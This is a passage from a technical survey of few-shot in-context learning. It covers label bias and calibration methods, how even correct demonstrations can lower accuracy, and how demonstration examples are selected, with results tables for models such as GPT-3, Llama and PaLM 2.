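| Most negative | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 1.60 | Negative |

All four reviews now have the correct label, and so do all the reviews in between. With two labels, this calculation is the same as moving the threshold from 0.5 to the content-free probability of "positive", which is 0.7 here, so how well it works depends on that estimate. If "N/A" had scored 0.60, the negative reviews between 0.60 and 0.68 would still have been labeled "positive". If it had scored 0.80, the positive reviews between 0.72 and 0.80 would have been labeled "negative".

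The choice of content-free input affects accuracy. On SST-2 with one example, GPT-3 scored 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.0% with the average of the three inputs.

Calibration often raised GPT-3's accuracy substantially. With four examples from AG News, average accuracy rose from 43.3% to 71.1% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and from 61.0% to 85.9% for the 175-billion-parameter one. The spread in accuracy across example sets fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points for the larger model but stayed at about 8 for the smaller one. Calibration made little difference when accuracy was already high. With eight examples from SST-2, the larger model scored 95.6% without it and 95.3% with it.

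### Ranking orders by entropy

Instead of correcting the probabilities, Lu and colleagues look for an order of the examples that gives balanced predictions in the first place. They first let the model write new inputs after each possible order of the examples. They discard any labels the model wrote, since these may be wrong, and pool the inputs into an unlabelled probing set. The model then labels this set under each order. The global entropy score of order m is

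GlobalE(m) = − Σ_v p_m(v) log p_m(v)

where p_m(v) is the share of the probing set that gets label v under order m. With two labels and natural logarithms, an even split scores 0.69, a 95-to-5 split scores 0.20, and giving every input the same label scores 0. Lu and colleagues kept the four orders with the highest scores out of 24.

Across eleven classification tasks, this improved accuracy by an average of 13% relative to the mean over all orders. For GPT-2 with 0.8 billion parameters on SST-2, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.8%, and the spread fell from 10.3 to 4.1 points. The four best orders chosen with labelled data averaged 88.9%, so using the score achieved most of the available gain. A second measure, local entropy, averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions and so penalises orders that make the model overconfident. It gave a smaller average gain of 9.6%.

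The score depends only on how often the model predicts each label, so a good order can score the same as one that makes the model guess evenly at random. It also favours balanced predictions even when the real labels are unbalanced. On RTE, a two-way inference test, the GPT-2 models stayed near chance even with the chosen orders. Lu and colleagues suggest that no good prompt may exist for models of that size on such tasks.

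In *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combine the two ideas. They calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for a content-free input, so each candidate prompt needs only one run of the model and no probing set. In the invented case, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give an entropy of 0.61, against a maximum of 0.69. They tried every selection and order of examples from a set of four and found that prompts with higher entropy were usually more accurate. For larger pools, they build the prompt one example at a time, each time adding to the front the example that raises the entropy most.

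### What a new threshold cannot repair

Calibration is more reliable at raising average accuracy than at narrowing the gap between example sets. When Zhang and colleagues tested 30 random example sets on the small GPT-2 model with contextual calibration, accuracy on AG News still ranged from 26.1% to 79.5%. In their comparison of five example sets, calibration raised the AG News average from 44.5% to 55.2%, but the spread grew from 9.3 to 12.0 points. On Amazon reviews, the average fell from 87.5% to 76.3%.

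The two small GPT-3 models benefited more. On AG News, the spread fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points for Ada and from 14.0 to 6.1 for Babbage. Lu and colleagues likewise found that calibrating a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 improved its accuracy considerably but left large differences between example orders.

Some of the remaining variation comes from poor estimates of the shift b. But a poor example set can also reduce the evidence s(x), which no estimate of b can correct. Suppose the positive reviews had scored 0.55 to 0.85 and the negative ones 0.50 to 0.80. The two ranges mostly overlap, so many reviews would get the wrong label at any threshold. A poor example set can therefore push accuracy to chance by shifting the scores, by making the scores of the two classes overlap, or both, and calibration corrects only the shift.

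### Later calibration methods

Later methods mainly change how they estimate the bias. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) identified a further problem, domain-label bias, in which the typical vocabulary of a task's texts favours one label. The paper therefore replaces "N/A" with random words drawn from those texts, a method called domain-context calibration.

Han and colleagues' prototypical calibration runs the model on unlabelled items from the task rather than on an artificial input. It sorts the resulting probabilities into as many clusters as there are labels and matches each cluster to a label. A test item then gets the label of the cluster it most likely belongs to. Across nine tasks and several models with up to 176 billion parameters, accuracy was on average 13 points higher than without calibration and 6 points higher than with contextual calibration.

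*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, which averages each label's probability over a batch of unlabelled test items and uses these averages in place of the content-free probabilities. In the invented case, if the scores are spread evenly within each range, the average probability of "positive" is about 0.72. This average becomes the new threshold, and it is just below the lowest score among the positive reviews, so every review is labelled correctly.

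Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 classification tasks with a small and a large version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They used one-shot prompts and five example sets.

| Method | Source of the bias estimate | Average accuracy, small PaLM 2 | Average accuracy, large PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | Content-free input | 62.4% | 77.8% |
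| Domain-context | Random words from the task's texts | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Prototypical | Clusters of unlabelled items | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| Batch | Average over unlabelled test items | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Contextual calibration made the small model worse on average, mostly because of tasks that compare two pieces of text. On QNLI, the model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.9%. The content-free prompt for such a task has "N/A" in both places, and the model may treat the two identical strings as a match, so that its answer reflects the apparent match as well as the bias from the examples. Batch calibration avoids this by using real pairs, and with it the model scored 82.5% on QNLI.

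Results on WiC, a test of word meanings, show how label bias can look like a missing ability. Batch calibration raised the small PaLM 2's score from 50.7% to 61.1% and the large one's from 51.4% to 64.8%, so both models could do the task to some extent despite their low uncalibrated scores. GPT-3's score of 49.4% on the same test is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, though it doesn't rule that out.

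Batch calibration treats any imbalance in the average probabilities as bias, even when the test items really are unbalanced. If 90% of the reviews in the invented case were positive, the average would be about 0.81, and roughly 40% of the positive reviews would fall below it and be labelled negative. Accuracy would be about 64%, compared with 90% for answering "positive" every time. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version with adjustable strength, which a user with labelled data can reduce if the full correction lowers accuracy.

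*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts contextual calibration to labels that span several tokens by first adjusting each label's probability for its length. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that content-free estimates take a lot of computation when a system picks new examples for every test item. Three content-free runs are enough for the whole test if the examples are fixed, but every item needs three extra runs if they change.

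### Tests on models from 2024 to 2026

In the most direct recent test of these methods, Guo and Yuan found that 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair collapsed to one label when given eight examples, with accuracy near chance. Contextual calibration restored the balance of answers in 16 of the 45. Batch calibration restored it in all 45 and brought accuracy back in 36. In those 36, the model was still separating the test items even though it gave nearly all of them the same label. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no useful information about the test item, so a better threshold could not help.

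The gap between the two methods was much wider with four labels. Of 894 collapsed cases on AG News sentences with various sets of label words, contextual calibration repaired 49 and batch calibration repaired 824. A single content-free estimate apparently can't capture the separate biases of four labels. The length-adjusted method repaired none of the 15 collapsed two-label cases on which Guo and Yuan tried it.

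Guo and Yuan regard batch calibration as a way to locate bias rather than a fix for a system in use, because it needs a batch of test items before it can correct any of them. *TriCalRAG* (2026), which studies how language models diagnose faults from computer logs, also compares contextual and batch calibration with uncorrected probabilities to check whether known label biases can explain very unbalanced diagnoses.

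The evidence for calibration comes from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters whose label probabilities are available, so it doesn't show how well calibration works on the largest commercial models. Users also can't calibrate a model when the provider hides these probabilities, but they can still choose a balanced example set. Ahmad and colleagues recommend doing this for judges and averaging the results over several sets, although Guo and Yuan's results with alternating labels show that a balanced set doesn't always work.

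### Why calibration does little for long free text

Contextual calibration can work on short generated answers. Zhao and colleagues corrected only the probabilities of the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens, which was enough because the first token nearly always determined the rest of the answer. When the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 had to copy a departure date after one example, calibration raised its accuracy from 42.3% to 65.6%. On LAMA with four examples, the largest GPT-3's accuracy hardly changed, from 62.0% to 61.8%.

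A summary or an essay has no decisive first token and no obvious neutral distribution to aim for. Two sentiment labels should be equally likely after "N/A", but a summary should be more likely to open with "The" than with "saxophone". Dividing by the content-free probabilities would penalise the ordinary words that most good summaries need. The correction would also have to change after every token, because each word alters what is likely to follow. Re-estimating it at each step would mean adding the unfinished summary to the content-free prompt, which would then have content.

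Even short answers can be hard to correct during generation. Guo and Yuan built contextual calibration into the decoding steps of the three diffusion models, with answers of at most three tokens, and repaired only 4 of 96 cases. Some of the 96 needed no repair, but in at least one of those the correction made the model give the other label too often. Zhao et al. and Zhou et al. both left calibration of open-ended generation to future work.

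When a model writes long text, a poor example set is more likely to affect the content, length and layout of the answer, or to make the model copy phrases from the examples. These effects don't shift answers between a few fixed labels, so there is no threshold to move. But if the output ends with a choice from a short list, such as a judge's written reasoning followed by "Yes" or "No", label bias can still affect that choice. Counting the final answers will show whether one of them is far too common.

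## Why correct examples can still mislead

A set of examples can have correct answers and balanced labels and still lower a model's accuracy. Correct answers guarantee only that the examples fit the intended task. The examples may also fit a different task, or their inputs may be unlike the test items.

### What examples convey besides the rule

An example shows how inputs relate to outputs, which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) changed these features separately to see which ones mattered. They tested six models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. They scored each model by the probability of the label given the text (direct scoring) and by the probability of the text given the label (channel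 scoring).

| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Labels drawn at random from the task's own labels | 0 to 5 points lower for nearly all models |
| Inputs taken from an unrelated collection of text | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to the score with no examples, or worse |

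The first row attracted the most attention because random labels would ruin ordinary training. Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly relied on tasks learned in pretraining, and that the examples helped select the right one.

The small average loss is weaker evidence than it looks. With direct scoring, several of the models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much on those datasets. Results also varied by dataset, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

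### Later findings on wrong labels

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reports larger losses for GPT-J in tests on 14 datasets, with up to 40 examples and a correction for label bias. With 40 examples, random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points compared with correct ones, and consistently wrong labels, such as "sport" for every animal, lowered it by 28. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples had taught, so it was following them rather than answering at random.

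Some larger models can learn a fully reversed rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when the examples swapped the two labels. A score that far below 50% means the model usually followed the swap. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than about chance. Instruction tuning made models more resistant to swapped labels. The base versions of PaLM, a Google model, went as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions didn't fall clearly below chance.

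Swapped labels can also leave a model at chance. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% on SST-2 with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight swapped ones. With the swapped examples, it followed the examples about half the time and the ordinary meaning of the labels the other half. Size alone doesn't determine the outcome, since *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters could learn swapped labels on some tasks.

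The 2022 result therefore doesn't justify leaving labels unchecked. Random labels contradict one another, so a model may rely on what it learned in training instead. But when labels are wrong in a consistent way, the model can learn a wrong rule from them. It can also learn a wrong rule from correct examples if that rule happens to fit them.

### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe how this could happen. During pretraining, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading in order to predict the next word. They propose that it treats a few-shot prompt the same way, by inferring a hidden task h from the example set D:

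p(y | x, D) = Σ_h p(y | x, h) p(h | D)

Each possible task makes its own prediction for test item x, and p(h | D) is the weight that the prediction gets. If the examples are independent once the task is known, Bayes' rule gives

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(example 1 | h) × … × p(example k | h)

where p(h) is the task's weight before the model reads any examples. The whole example counts as evidence, including its input. This fits the finding by Min and colleagues that unrelated inputs lower scores.

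The earlier film reviews, labelled A and B, could fit the intended task (negative or positive) or a rival one (about the acting or about the film). Suppose the rival starts with a weight of 20%, and every example is either a negative comment on the acting, labelled A, or a positive comment on the film, labelled B. Both tasks predict these labels correctly. But reviews in a sentiment task could mention anything, so inputs that always mention the acting or the film are more likely under the rival task, say twice as likely per example.

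| Examples in the prompt | Weight of the rival task | Probability of B for "Amazing acting." |
|---|---|---|
| Two of this kind | 50% | 50% |
| Four of this kind | 80% | 20% |
| Four of this kind, then "Wonderful acting." labelled B | 7% | 93% |

The correct answer is B, but with four correct examples the model answers A. The fifth example corrects this because its label differs between the two tasks. (The last row uses a 1% probability that the rival task would give that label.) More examples like the first four would have made the error worse.

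Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, predictions become as accurate as the task allows. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly, that the task appeared in that distribution and that the examples are typical of the task. It also requires each example to distinguish the right task from every rival h by more than the noise that comes from joining unrelated examples together:

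Σ_j KL_j(h* ‖ h) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here h* is the right task, and KL_j measures how differently the two tasks predict the j-th token of an example. The two ε terms measure the noise at the start of each example and at the separators. Longer examples add more terms to the sum, which makes the tasks easier to tell apart. The result assumes that the examples are typical, so it doesn't cover an unrepresentative set. It also describes the limit of many examples, so it gives no guarantee for a set of four.

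Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial documents generated from known hidden tasks. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and in-context learning failed on tasks that were not in the training data. The simple formula above doesn't account for this order effect, because multiplying the same terms in a different order gives the same weights.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

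In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct examples can do harm. They began with 32 examples from SST-2 and replaced some with edited versions that had the opposite sentiment, updating the labels so that every example stayed correct. One positive example reads "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful." The edited version begins "I can't say" and is labeled "negative". Each example came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis. They tested 15 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 100 random seeds for each condition.

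As a control, they instead replaced the inputs with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east." These are some of the average accuracies on ordinary test sentences:

| Model | No examples | 32 original | 16 edited, 16 original | 32 edited | 32 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
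| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Editing half the examples had little effect, and every model still scored at least 95%. With all 32 examples edited, 12 of the 15 models scored below their zero-shot accuracy, seven of them by more than 5 points. The zero-shot scores are consistent with a test set of only 110 sentences, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but the largest drops are far too large for that.

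The irrelevant sentences usually did much less damage, so general disruption of the prompt can't explain most of the loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models learn the reversal as part of the rule. In the edited set, a favourable word such as "wonderful" can appear in an example labelled "negative", and a model that relies on single words may apply that pattern to ordinary reviews.

Label bias could also contribute. Reversing an example's sentiment changes its label, which can unbalance the set, and the control doesn't test for this because it changes only the inputs. Results on reasoning tasks are more informative because the edits left the answers unchanged, so a change in label balance can't have caused any loss of accuracy. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight logic examples and shuffled the premises. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%,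 slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its zero-shot score of 56.5%, and Gemma 4 31B lost only 1.3 points. These losses are smaller than the worst ones on SST-2.

The original examples could be harmful too. Qiu and colleagues also edited the test sentences in the same way, and ran the models on those:

| Model | No examples | 32 original | 32 edited |
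|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7% | 46.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 15.8% |

Ordinary, correct examples lowered accuracy for 11 of the 15 models, often to chance or below. Llama 2 7B could classify these sentences well without examples, so its few-shot score of 48.0% doesn't mean it lacked the ability. For most models, examples that matched the test sentences restored much of the accuracy or raised it above the zero-shot level.

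### Correctness and usefulness

Qiu and colleagues separate two properties of an example. It is correct if its output is the right one for its input. Its usefulness is the change in the error rate when someone removes it from the prompt:

usefulness of example i = R_Q(D without i) − R_Q(D)

An example's usefulness is how much adding it to the prompt lowers R_Q, the model's error rate on test items of type Q. If R_Q rises from 6% without the example to 10% with it, the usefulness is −4 points, so the example is harmful. Whether an example is correct depends only on the example and the task, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the other examples and the test items. The same edited review can therefore increase errors on ordinary reviews and reduce them on edited ones.

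To link usefulness to the mix of examples, Qiu and colleagues suppose that the model gives each example a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Let m be the total weight on edited examples and w the weight of one of them. Removing that example changes m to (m − w)/(1 − w), a decrease of w(1 − m)/(1 − w). If the error rate rises by R′(m) per unit of m, then

usefulness ≈ −R′(m) × w(1 − m)/(1 − w)

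With 16 edited examples out of 32, all weighted equally, removing one lowers the edited share, m, from 50% to 48.4%. Llama 2 7B's error rate on ordinary reviews rose from 5.0% to 19.7% as the edited share went from 50% to 75%. At that rate, each edited example adds about 1 percentage point to the error rate.

Removing examples one at a time to test them can miss a fault that the whole set shares. When all 32 examples are edited, m is 1 and the formula gives each a usefulness of about zero, because removing one leaves 31 of the same kind. Yet together the edited examples lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 100.0% to 56.9%.

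The weights are part of an idealised explanation, and nobody has measured them directly. They probably depend on an example's position in the prompt, but in different ways for different models. With 28 edited examples, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when they came last and 70.1% when they came first. Llama 3.1 8B did better with them last, scoring 92.8% compared with 85.2% when they came first.

### Positive and negative examples

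An example can also help the model on one test item and hurt it on another. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied this in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (2023), using code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 era. They took eight worked examples for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tried each one alone with every test item. They called an example positive for an item if the model then answered correctly, and negative if it didn't.

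For about 83% of the problems, at least one of the eight examples was positive, but using all eight together gave only about 60% accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is poor at picking out the positive example and that the others interfere with it.

A user could not expect to reach 83%, because finding the positive example requires knowing the answer. The figure also includes some luck from having eight attempts at each problem. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whatever the example, would still solve 83% of the problems at least once.

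Chen and colleagues found that, contrary to what one might expect, adding positive examples to the first one lowered accuracy on easy problems, where at least six of the eight examples were positive. On hard problems, where at most one was positive, adding negative examples raised accuracy.

Much of this follows from the definitions. An example counts as positive if the model answers correctly when it is the only example in the prompt. That prompt is therefore essentially 100% accurate and any change can only lower its accuracy, while a prompt with one negative example starts at essentially 0% and can only improve. The result shows that an example's effect on its own doesn't predict its effect in a set, but it isn't evidence that adding negative examples helps.

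### Where the explanations disagree

In the Bayesian account, the examples serve as evidence about the task. But the model may instead mostly copy earlier answers. Halawi and colleagues found some support for copying in GPT-J. Some of its late attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, picked up wrong labels from similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, and had almost no effect when the labels were correct.

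The two explanations seem to predict different results for nonsense labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave four base models descriptions of animals with labels drawn from five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Liu argues that a Bayesian model should learn little from labels that match no sensible task and fall back on normal answers. Instead, the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer.

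This rules out a version of the Bayesian account in which every possible task is meaningful. A model could also give weight to a task such as "answer with one of the words used so far", because repeated patterns are common in ordinary text, and it would then behave as Liu observed. But the account is hard to test if it can add a new hidden task to explain each result. Its clearest testable prediction is that an example that fits only some of the likely tasks should help more than another that fits them all.

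Larger models were more likely to follow swapped labels, but smaller models usually lost more accuracy from the edited reviews. This may be because larger models interpret the negation in "I can't say" correctly, so they don't treat the edited reviews as mislabelled. That doesn't explain why Llama 2 70B lost 12.4 points when Llama 2 13B lost only 2.7.

Two of the smallest models did worse on edited test sentences when the examples matched them, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues' explanation predicts. Qwen3.5 2B's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 15.8%. Reversing all its answers would have given 84.2%, so the model could tell the two classes apart but usually swapped their labels, even though all 32 examples were labeled correctly.

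## Methods for selecting examples

An example's usefulness depends on the model, the other examples and the test item. Selection methods therefore use substitutes that are easier to measure, such as how closely the example resembles the test item or how well the model did on earlier prompts that contained it.

### One set for the whole test or a new set for each item

Some methods use one set of examples for every test item, while others choose a new set for each item. *STAYKATE* (2024), which combines the two approaches for scientific texts, calls them static and dynamic selection. Static selection can start from a large pool of unlabelled texts, because people only have to label the few it picks. Dynamic selection needs a pool that already has labels, because any example in it may be chosen for some test item.

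When every item gets the same examples, the score shows how well the model does under one prompt, but when each item gets a new set, the score also depends on the retriever, the program that picks the examples. If the retriever finds five examples that all have the correct label, the model only has to copy that label.

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested how well a retriever could classify film reviews without GPT-3, by taking a majority vote among the labels of the retrieved examples. With a general-purpose retriever, the vote scored 50.2%, about chance, while GPT-3 scored 92.0% using the same retriever. With a retriever trained on sentiment labels, the vote scored 92.5% and GPT-3 scored 93.4%, only 0.9 points higher. Such a vote takes very little compute, and without one it is hard to tell how much the model contributes to a score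 when examples are retrieved for each item.

### Similarity

The simplest form of dynamic selection picks the examples nearest to the test item. Liu and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Use a sentence encoder to turn every input in the pool into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Turn the test item into an embedding in the same way.
3. Find the k inputs in the pool whose embeddings are closest to it.
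4. Put those k examples, with their outputs, in the prompt.

Selecting examples with an encoder requires a labelled pool but no extra runs of the language model. The encoder processes the pool once and then each test item as it arrives. An older alternative, BM25, needs no encoder and ranks examples by the words they share with the test item, giving more weight to rare words.

Given three examples from SST-2, GPT-3 scored 92.0% on longer film reviews when the examples were the most similar to the review, and averaged 88.0%, with a spread of 2.7 points, when they were random. On 100 factual questions, it scored 46% with the ten most similar examples and 31% with the ten least similar. The second comparison shows that similar examples work better than very dissimilar ones, but it doesn't compare them with random examples.

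On the film reviews, encoders fine-tuned on inference and sentence-matching tasks gave a lower score than the general-purpose encoder, about 90%.

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever on evidence of which examples help a language model. Their tasks convert requests into formal notation. For instance, "call Zoey's wife" becomes a nested command to create a call to a contact. They prepared the training data as follows:

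1. For each labelled case (x, y), use BM25 to find 50 other cases with outputs similar to y.
2. Put each candidate alone in a prompt before x, and record the probability that the language model gives to the correct output y.
3. Mark the five candidates with the highest probabilities as positive and the five with the lowest as negative.

They then trained two encoders, one for test items and one for examples. The similarity of item x and example e is the inner product of their embeddings, and training minimises

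loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, e⁻))) ]

where e⁺ is a positive example and the sum runs over the negative ones. The loss falls as the positive example moves closer to x and the negative ones move away. Selection is fast after training, but preparing the data is expensive. One of their tasks, BREAK, has 44,000 training cases, so the second step takes about 2.2 million runs.

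These are the scores for GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Selection method | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Nearest by sentence embedding | 21.6% | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| BM25 | 26.0% | 52.9% | 46.1% |
| Trained retriever | 31.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Ranking that uses the correct answer | 43.1% | 71.6% | 73.7% |

The last row is an upper bound, not a usable method, because it requires the test item's answer. BM25 alone achieved about four-fifths of the trained retriever's gain over random selection. The gains are probably large because the output has to follow an exact notation, and random examples often lack the commands used in the answer. The prompts held as many examples as would fit in 2,048 tokens, so the results don't show what a retriever adds to a prompt with only a few examples.

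Similar examples don't always help. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on SST-2. The model scored 89.7% with no examples, 72.1% with the most similar example, 56.3% with the two most similar and 65.5% with the eight most similar. The researchers didn't test random examples, so the drop could come from the examples' similarity or from few-shot prompting in general. Qwen3 1.7B improved on the same task, from 81.5% with no examples to 88.0% with the two most similar.

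### Diversity and coverage

Both kinds of retriever score each example separately, so they can fill a prompt with several versions of the same case. Maximal marginal relevance avoids this by subtracting a penalty for similarity to the examples already chosen. At each step it adds the example d with the highest value of

λ × sim(d, x) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

where x is the test item, the maximum is over the examples s chosen so far, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the method has already chosen example A, the nearest to the test item. Two candidates remain:

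| Candidate | Similarity to the test item | Similarity to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.97 = −0.045 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.225 |

This method picks C, whereas similarity alone would pick B, which is almost a copy of A. The method would pick B only if λ were above about 0.84. It uses the same embeddings as a nearest-neighbour search and adds little computation, but someone has to choose λ, preferably on a development set.

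A determinantal point process scores whole sets instead of adding one example at a time. It gives each set a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from the examples' relevance and their similarity to one another. For two examples with relevance q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the determinant is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

This is close to zero when the two examples are nearly identical. If relevance means similarity to the test item, the set of A and C is about 11 times as probable as the set of A and B. Schoch and Ji describe a version that learns the matrix from data, which adds a training stage.

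Vote-k is meant for cases where labels are scarce. It chooses which texts in an unlabelled pool people should label, and lowers the scores of candidates that resemble texts already chosen. It also chooses texts across a range of model confidence. For each test item, the most similar examples from this small labelled set then go into the prompt.

Coverage methods choose sets of examples that together contain everything the test item needs. For a request to book a meeting with a colleague's manager on Friday, one example might show how to refer to a manager and another how to write a day. These methods work well when the parts of an answer are easy to identify, as in formal notation. They are harder to apply to a sentiment task, where a review has no comparable parts.

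Schoch and Ji cite work that compared selecting examples by similarity, by diversity and by a mixture of both, and found that none was best on every dataset. Selecting by diversity alone also adds less when the pool is varied, because a random draw from it is already fairly diverse.

### Measured usefulness

Other methods run the model on many prompts and record which examples appear in the successful ones. Chang and Jia (2023) proposed two such scores, which Schoch and Ji summarise. The first is the average accuracy on a development set when the example appears with random companions. The second comes from a linear model that predicts the results from the examples in the prompt. In its simplest form,

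accuracy(S) ≈ c + sum of wᵢ over the examples i in set S

where the weight wᵢ estimates how much example i adds. Chang and Jia's version also takes account of each example's position. They keep the examples with the best scores and draw prompts from this smaller pool, aiming for higher average and worst-case accuracy than the full pool gives.

The main drawback is the number of model runs required. Suppose the pool has 100 examples and each prompt holds four. With 1,000 random sets, each example appears about 40 times, and testing every set on 100 development cases takes 100,000 runs. The scores also depend on the development set, so they may not apply to test items of a different kind. Examples with high average scores may also work poorly together. In the Monte Carlo study described earlier, random examples could beat a set of individually high-scoring ones.

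Zhang, Feng and Tan, whose experiments showed that some example sets have no good order, used reinforcement learning to train a selection policy. The policy adds one example at a time and is rewarded during training based on the model's accuracy with the resulting prompt. Each choice can take the earlier ones into account, unlike in methods that score examples individually. The policy improved on random selection for GPT-2, but the gain was small for the smallest GPT-3 model and shrank further for larger ones.

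#### Cheaper trial runs with state space models

Testing many sets of examples takes especially large amounts of computation when the prompts are long, because attention in a transformer, the standard design for language models, requires computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length. *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by using state space models. These process a text once from start to finish and keep a summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length.

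One method trains small state space models to compress the examples into internal states equivalent to 16 tokens. The language model reads these states in place of the full examples, which changes its output by less than 0.7%. The method then tests many random sets on validation cases and scores each example by the average loss of the sets that contain it, where a lower loss means better predictions. The examples with the lowest average loss form one fixed set for the whole test.

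They tested a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using 50 examples:

| Task | Random | Nearest by embedding | Selected by average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 74.7% | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| Poem Sentiment | 57.3% | 63.8% | 78.6% |
| Modular Addition | 53.2% | 60.3% | 81.8% |
| Coin Flip | 55.3% | 45.5% | 85.3% |
| Edge Existence | 48.9% | 58.3% | 83.6% |

Edge Existence is a yes-or-no task about graphs. With random examples the model appeared to be guessing, but other examples from the same pool raised its score by 35 points. The prompt was the same for every item, so the gain can't have come from a retriever supplying the answer to each one. This is strong evidence that the random examples hid an ability the model already had, though the result covers only one small model and used far more examples than most few-shot prompts contain.

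On Coin Flip, where the model must work out whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, choosing the examples most similar to the test question worked worse than choosing examples at random. This may be because two such problems can have almost the same wording but opposite answers.

#### Robot policies

*Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the similarity of examples with their measured usefulness for a model that controls a simulated robot. The examples are recordings of successful attempts at tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. At each moment, the model retrieves the four recorded frames that look most like its current view.

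For each task, they drew 60 random pools of five recordings from the 20 available and made ten attempts with each pool. They fitted a linear model to the success rates and kept the five recordings with the highest weights. They then tested the pools from starting positions not used in the scoring, with 760 attempts for each method across 19 tasks.

| Pool of five recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
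| Highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the starting scene | 55.7% |
| Random | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

Picking recordings of a task by similarity worked no better than picking them at random. Similarity was better at telling tasks apart, but only when their scenes looked different. When two tasks shared a scene, only about half of the nearest recordings came from the right task. The model still retrieved similar frames from every pool of recordings, including the random ones, so the comparison tests similarity only as a way to choose the pool.

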